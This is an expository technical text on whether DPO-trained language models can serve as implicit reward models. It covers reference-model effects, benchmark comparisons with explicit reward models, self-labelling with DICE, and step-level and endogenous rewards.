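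## Can the trained policy serve as a reward model for new responses?

In the online experiments by Swamy and colleagues, a second network ranked the policy's new summaries. A DPO-trained policy already has its own score, the implicit reward. Anyone with the policy and its reference model can compute this score for any response, including those no labeller has seen. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO would generalise beyond its training data compared with an explicit reward model, and results from later experiments have been mixed.

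### Scoring a response

To score a response, one runs its text through the policy and the reference, adds up the token log-probabilities from each, and subtracts the second total from the first. Suppose D and E are new responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Tokens | Policy's log-probability | Reference's log-probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 200 | −210 | −230 | 20 |
| E | 40 | −105 | −110 | 5 |

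D has the higher implicit reward, although the policy is far more likely to write E. Multiplying both differences by β doesn't change the ranking, but it does change the predicted probability that labellers prefer D, which is 82% if β is 0.1 and 54% if β is 0.01. Implicit rewards can be compared only between responses to the same prompt, because they leave out a term that varies between prompts.

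Dividing each difference by the number of tokens gives 0.10 for D and 0.125 for E, which reverses the ranking. DPO's loss uses the sum, so training fits the sum to the labels.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) ranks DPO models in this way alongside explicit reward models. The benchmark has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with two responses, one verifiably better than the other. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher, so random guessing gives 50%.

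### When the reference is missing or wrong

Developers sometimes release a DPO model without its reference. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a common workaround, treating the reference probability as 1, so the score is just the policy's log-probability. In the example, E would then score 105 higher than D, mostly because E is shorter.

Lambert and colleagues tested this workaround on 14 DPO models. Average accuracy fell for all of them, by 4.5 to 18 percentage points. The table shows three of the models.

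| Model | Average with reference | Average without | Change in easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

Using the wrong reference was worse than using none. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar base model for the correct reference, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. A mismatched reference may also explain why the Qwen model scored only 53.6% on easy chat with its assumed reference, since its developers had not clearly documented which one they used.

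The formula produces a number for any two models, so its output won't reveal such a mistake. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) deliberately uses it to compare Llama and Gemma models, which different companies trained. Asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, Llama leans towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love". This difference between the models should not be read as a reward that some group of labellers held.

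Mathematics seems to be an exception. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), a DPO-trained scorer picked one of 64 solutions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to each problem. Its pick was correct 57.0% of the time with the reference and 57.6% without it, compared with 44.6% for a single solution. Even the untrained reference, scoring solutions by its own log-probability, reached 52.2%. A competent model probably assigns low probability to wrong steps and buggy code, so in mathematics and coding the reference's log-probability contains useful information, which the usual formula subtracts. That would also fit the small changes in the reasoning column above.

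### Early comparisons with explicit reward models

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both types of reward model on the same comparisons. They started from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B or Mistral-7B, trained on one of three preference datasets, and tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, which is about even. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. For example, with Gemma-2B trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, both scored 70.8% on held-out pairs, but on the other datasets the implicit reward scored 59.7% and the explicit model 64.1%.

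Because the datasets differ in both prompts and responses, Lin and colleagues also varied each separately. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of forum posts and testing on summaries of news articles, and changed the responses by having a newer model answer familiar prompts. The explicit model did better in both tests. It was also more useful for labelling new pairs for further training. After two more rounds of DPO, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with labels from the explicit reward and to 11.13% with labels from the implicit one.

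On RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter explicit model led with 89.0, while Tülu 2 70B, a much larger DPO model, scored 76.1. On test sets from older preference datasets, Tülu scored 52.8%, barely better than guessing, while the leading explicit models scored between 71% and 75%. But these models had different training data, and some of the explicit ones had trained on data from the same sources as the older test sets. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether a model can detect subtle errors regardless of style, instead reports that DPO models outperform explicit ones.

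The absolute scores from 2024 are out of date. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor on which models score about 20 points lower. On *RMGAP* (2026), which covers more diverse preferences, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO model scored 55.4 and a recent explicit reward model of the same size scored 70.0. This agrees with the finding by Lin and colleagues, but it is not a controlled replication because the models' training data also differed.

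### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

The gap is puzzling because explicit and implicit reward models can share a network, a dataset and a loss. They differ in how they compute the reward. An explicit model multiplies the network's internal vector for the finished response, h(x, y), by a trained vector u, while an implicit model adds up log-probabilities. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the gap in this difference in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

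Their Theorem 1 shows that an implicit reward model can recognise good responses without learning to write them. This counts against a popular explanation, which they tested first, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to do both. An implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β), which is about 148 when δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. If the reference solves a problem once in a billion attempts, a policy can therefore judge solutions perfectly while still solving the problem no more than about 148 times in a billion.

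Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model never generated a valid route, but its implicit reward was correct on 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model.

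In ordinary mathematics, too, the model that scores responses best isn't necessarily the one that solves problems best. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, DPO produced the best scorer but reduced the model's accuracy at solving problems from 45.2% to 25.8%. KTO produced the worst scorer but was the only method that improved the model's own solutions, raising accuracy to 46.6%. Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the success of online training concerns how well the policy writes, so these results don't refute it, but they count against using it to explain why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately.

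What Razin and colleagues propose instead is that implicit rewards depend too much on the particular tokens in a response. Suppose the internal vectors stay fixed, so that only the last layer learns. One training step on an explicit model changes the score of a new response y in proportion to

h(x, y) · (h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l))

The score depends on the words only through their vectors, so a model that has learned to prefer "Yes" to "No" will also score "Sure" above "Never" if the vector for "Sure" resembles the one for "Yes" and the vector for "Never" resembles the one for "No".

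For an implicit reward under the same assumptions, the step raises the logit of "Yes", lowers that of "No" and leaves all the others unchanged. "Sure" and "Never" therefore stay tied, however long training lasts. Theorem 2 generalises this example. With fixed internal vectors and one-token responses, an implicit reward is at most 50% accurate on pairs of unseen tokens, whereas an explicit reward can rank them all correctly.

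With longer responses, the effect can be worse than a tie. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others that would fit equally well in the same position, so training can lower the score of a response that means the same as the winner. (The same dynamics cause likelihood displacement.) To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both types of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

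The larger experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy after training on UltraFeedback, which is mostly general chat, or on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
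| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

New wording hurts the implicit reward more than it hurts an explicit reward model, as the theory predicts, but a new subject does not. After training on chat, the implicit reward was ten points better on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, both types were close to guessing on chat and code. Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit reward sometimes does better. Many of RewardBench's code pairs differ by only one or two tokens, so sensitivity to individual tokens might be an advantage there, but nobody has tested this.

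The ten-point advantage may also depend on the explicit model's training. Lin and colleagues tested Gemma-2B on RewardBench's reasoning questions. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 71.7% and the explicit one 83.0%. When they trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena instead, the implicit reward led by 73.6% to 62.0%.

Razin and colleagues also ruled out two smaller differences as the cause of the gap. The gap remained when the explicit model used the internal vectors of all the tokens, as an implicit reward does. It also remained when the implicit reward had no reference.

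### Would more comparisons help?

Some of these errors would disappear with more data of the same kind. The held-out UltraFeedback pairs come from the same sources as the training pairs, so unlimited comparisons would determine the reward gaps in them if labellers followed Bradley–Terry and the network were large enough. The implicit reward's 64.6% is therefore an ordinary failure to generalise from a finite sample.

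If a model is trained only on chat, however, its comparisons do not determine the score of a mathematical proof, just as comparisons of A and B did not determine C's probability. The score can still be useful, as the 72% shows, but no amount of chat data would guarantee that.

The same comparisons also leave an explicit reward model's scores on mathematics unconstrained, so identifiability can't explain why one type of model beats the other on the same test. In the example with one-token answers, the data don't determine how either model ranks "Sure" and "Never". The explicit model uses similarity of meaning to rank them, while the implicit one scores them equally.

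Someone who no longer has the reference model cannot compute the reward gaps between compared responses, even though training determined them. The unknown shift in reward for each prompt does not affect any of the accuracies in this section, because both responses in every test pair answer the same prompt, so the shift cancels.

### Labelling new pairs

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a DPO-trained model to label its own training data. Their method, DICE, works in rounds:

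1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The implicit reward, computed from the current policy and the previous one, scores them.
3. The highest and lowest scorers become a new winner and loser.
4. DPO trains on a mixture of new and original pairs, with the current policy as the reference.

The scores favour long responses. In the first round, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract α times the length from each score and choose α so that winners and losers are about equally long. Much of the method's success comes from this correction. One round of training a Zephyr model only on new pairs raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.69% to 13.32% without the correction and to 18.88% with it. Doubling α made responses too short and lowered the win rate to 14.40%.

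After two rounds of the full method, Zephyr reached 20.71%, and a Llama 3 model rose from 18.20% to 27.55%. When the two further rounds used only the original pairs instead, Zephyr fell to 4.96% and Llama rose only to 21.04%.

All 16 responses answer the same prompt, so the unknown shift between prompts doesn't affect their ranking. The value of β doesn't affect it either, unless the score includes the length correction, whose effect depends on the size of α relative to β times the log-ratio. The more serious problem is that no labeller has compared the new responses, so their scores are extrapolations.

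The extrapolations were fairly good on this task. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge 500 pairs of responses from the first round. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's judgement on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained from the same base model on the same data, and 65.6% for one trained on about nine times as much data. This contrasts with the results of Lin and colleagues, perhaps because the implicit reward here was scoring text from the policy that defines it.

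Even a perfect implicit reward would give the policy no new information about people's preferences. In the example with responses A, B and C, training for two rounds at β = 1, with unlimited labels from such a reward in the second, gives the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. Self-labelling therefore moves the policy further in a direction it has already learned. This can help if the first round stopped too early, but it also amplifies errors. Chen and colleagues mix in original pairs partly for this reason, and they saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds.

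### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which is useful for finding mistakes and for guiding reinforcement learning. Training one normally requires a label for every step. Yuan and colleagues point out that an implicit reward trained only on whole solutions already gives a score to every partial one. Add up the log-ratios of the tokens so far, multiply by β, and call the result q. Their Proposition 3.1 states that

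q = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where r is the implicit reward of a finished response and the average is over the ways the reference might finish the text. The score of a step is the change in q that it causes.

In the earlier example where B and C both begin with the token k, the reference continues to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. The implicit rewards of B and C are 0.051 and 0.744, and the formula gives q = 0.388 for k, which equals k's log-ratio. This value lies between the average of the two rewards weighted by the reference probabilities, 0.328, and the larger reward, 0.744, as Proposition 3.2 requires.

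The identity is exact, but it holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the model's own score for the whole solution, not that either is correct. It also leaves the token rewards ambiguous, because different ways of dividing the reward among the steps lead to the same scores.

This hardly matters for choosing between finished solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. They then rated each new solution by its lowest step score and picked the highest-rated of 4, 16 or 64. Averaged over the three models that wrote the solutions, the pick was correct 50.4% of the time with the DPO version. It was correct 47.8% of the time with their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many continuations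 and needed at least 38 times as much computation. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit model did not improve it.

Judging individual steps is riskier. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the total for a complete response, while judging steps relies on partial totals. This mismatch would be harmless with unlimited data and a model that can represent the optimal policy, because correct totals for all complete responses determine every partial total. With finite data, errors in the scores for individual steps can cancel in the total, and the loss doesn't penalise errors that cancel.

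*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) adds that training weights every step of a solution equally, whichever step decided the outcome. This is because the gradient of the loss multiplies the contributions of all the tokens in a response by one shared weight. The paper proposes learning how much credit each step deserves. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) finds token scores too noisy for conversations and scores whole turns instead. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) lists this method and iStar among those that take step-level credit from DPO-trained models.

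### Reading a reward from the logits

A more ambitious proposal does without preference data altogether. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 result that finds an "endogenous reward" in any model trained to predict the next token. The argument assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts. The model's logits f(s, a) then play the part of Q-values, which measure the total future reward after choosing token a in the text s. Subtracting the value of the resulting text s′ leaves the reward of the token itself:

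r(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ_a exp f(s, a)

and V is zero once the response is finished.

*LC-ERD* (2026) presents a proof that the logits are identical to these Q-values. But next-token training depends on the logits only through the probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit at one point in the text leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, adding 1 to the logits of b and c after k lowers k's reward by 1 and raises the rewards of b and c by 1. This is potential-based shaping again, and no amount of training text can identify which set of rewards is right.

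The total reward for a complete response does not have this ambiguity. Since f(s, a) equals log π(a|s) + V(s), the intermediate values cancel when the token rewards are summed, leaving log π(y|x) + V(x). V(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks those responses by log-probability alone, as a DPO model would without its reference. This ranking favours short, predictable text unless the expert demonstrations were distributed according to quality, which ordinary web text is not.

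*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this preference for predictable text a triviality bias. It corrects the bias by combining a specialist policy, fine-tuned on high-quality examples, with a generalist policy, so the score again depends on comparing two models.
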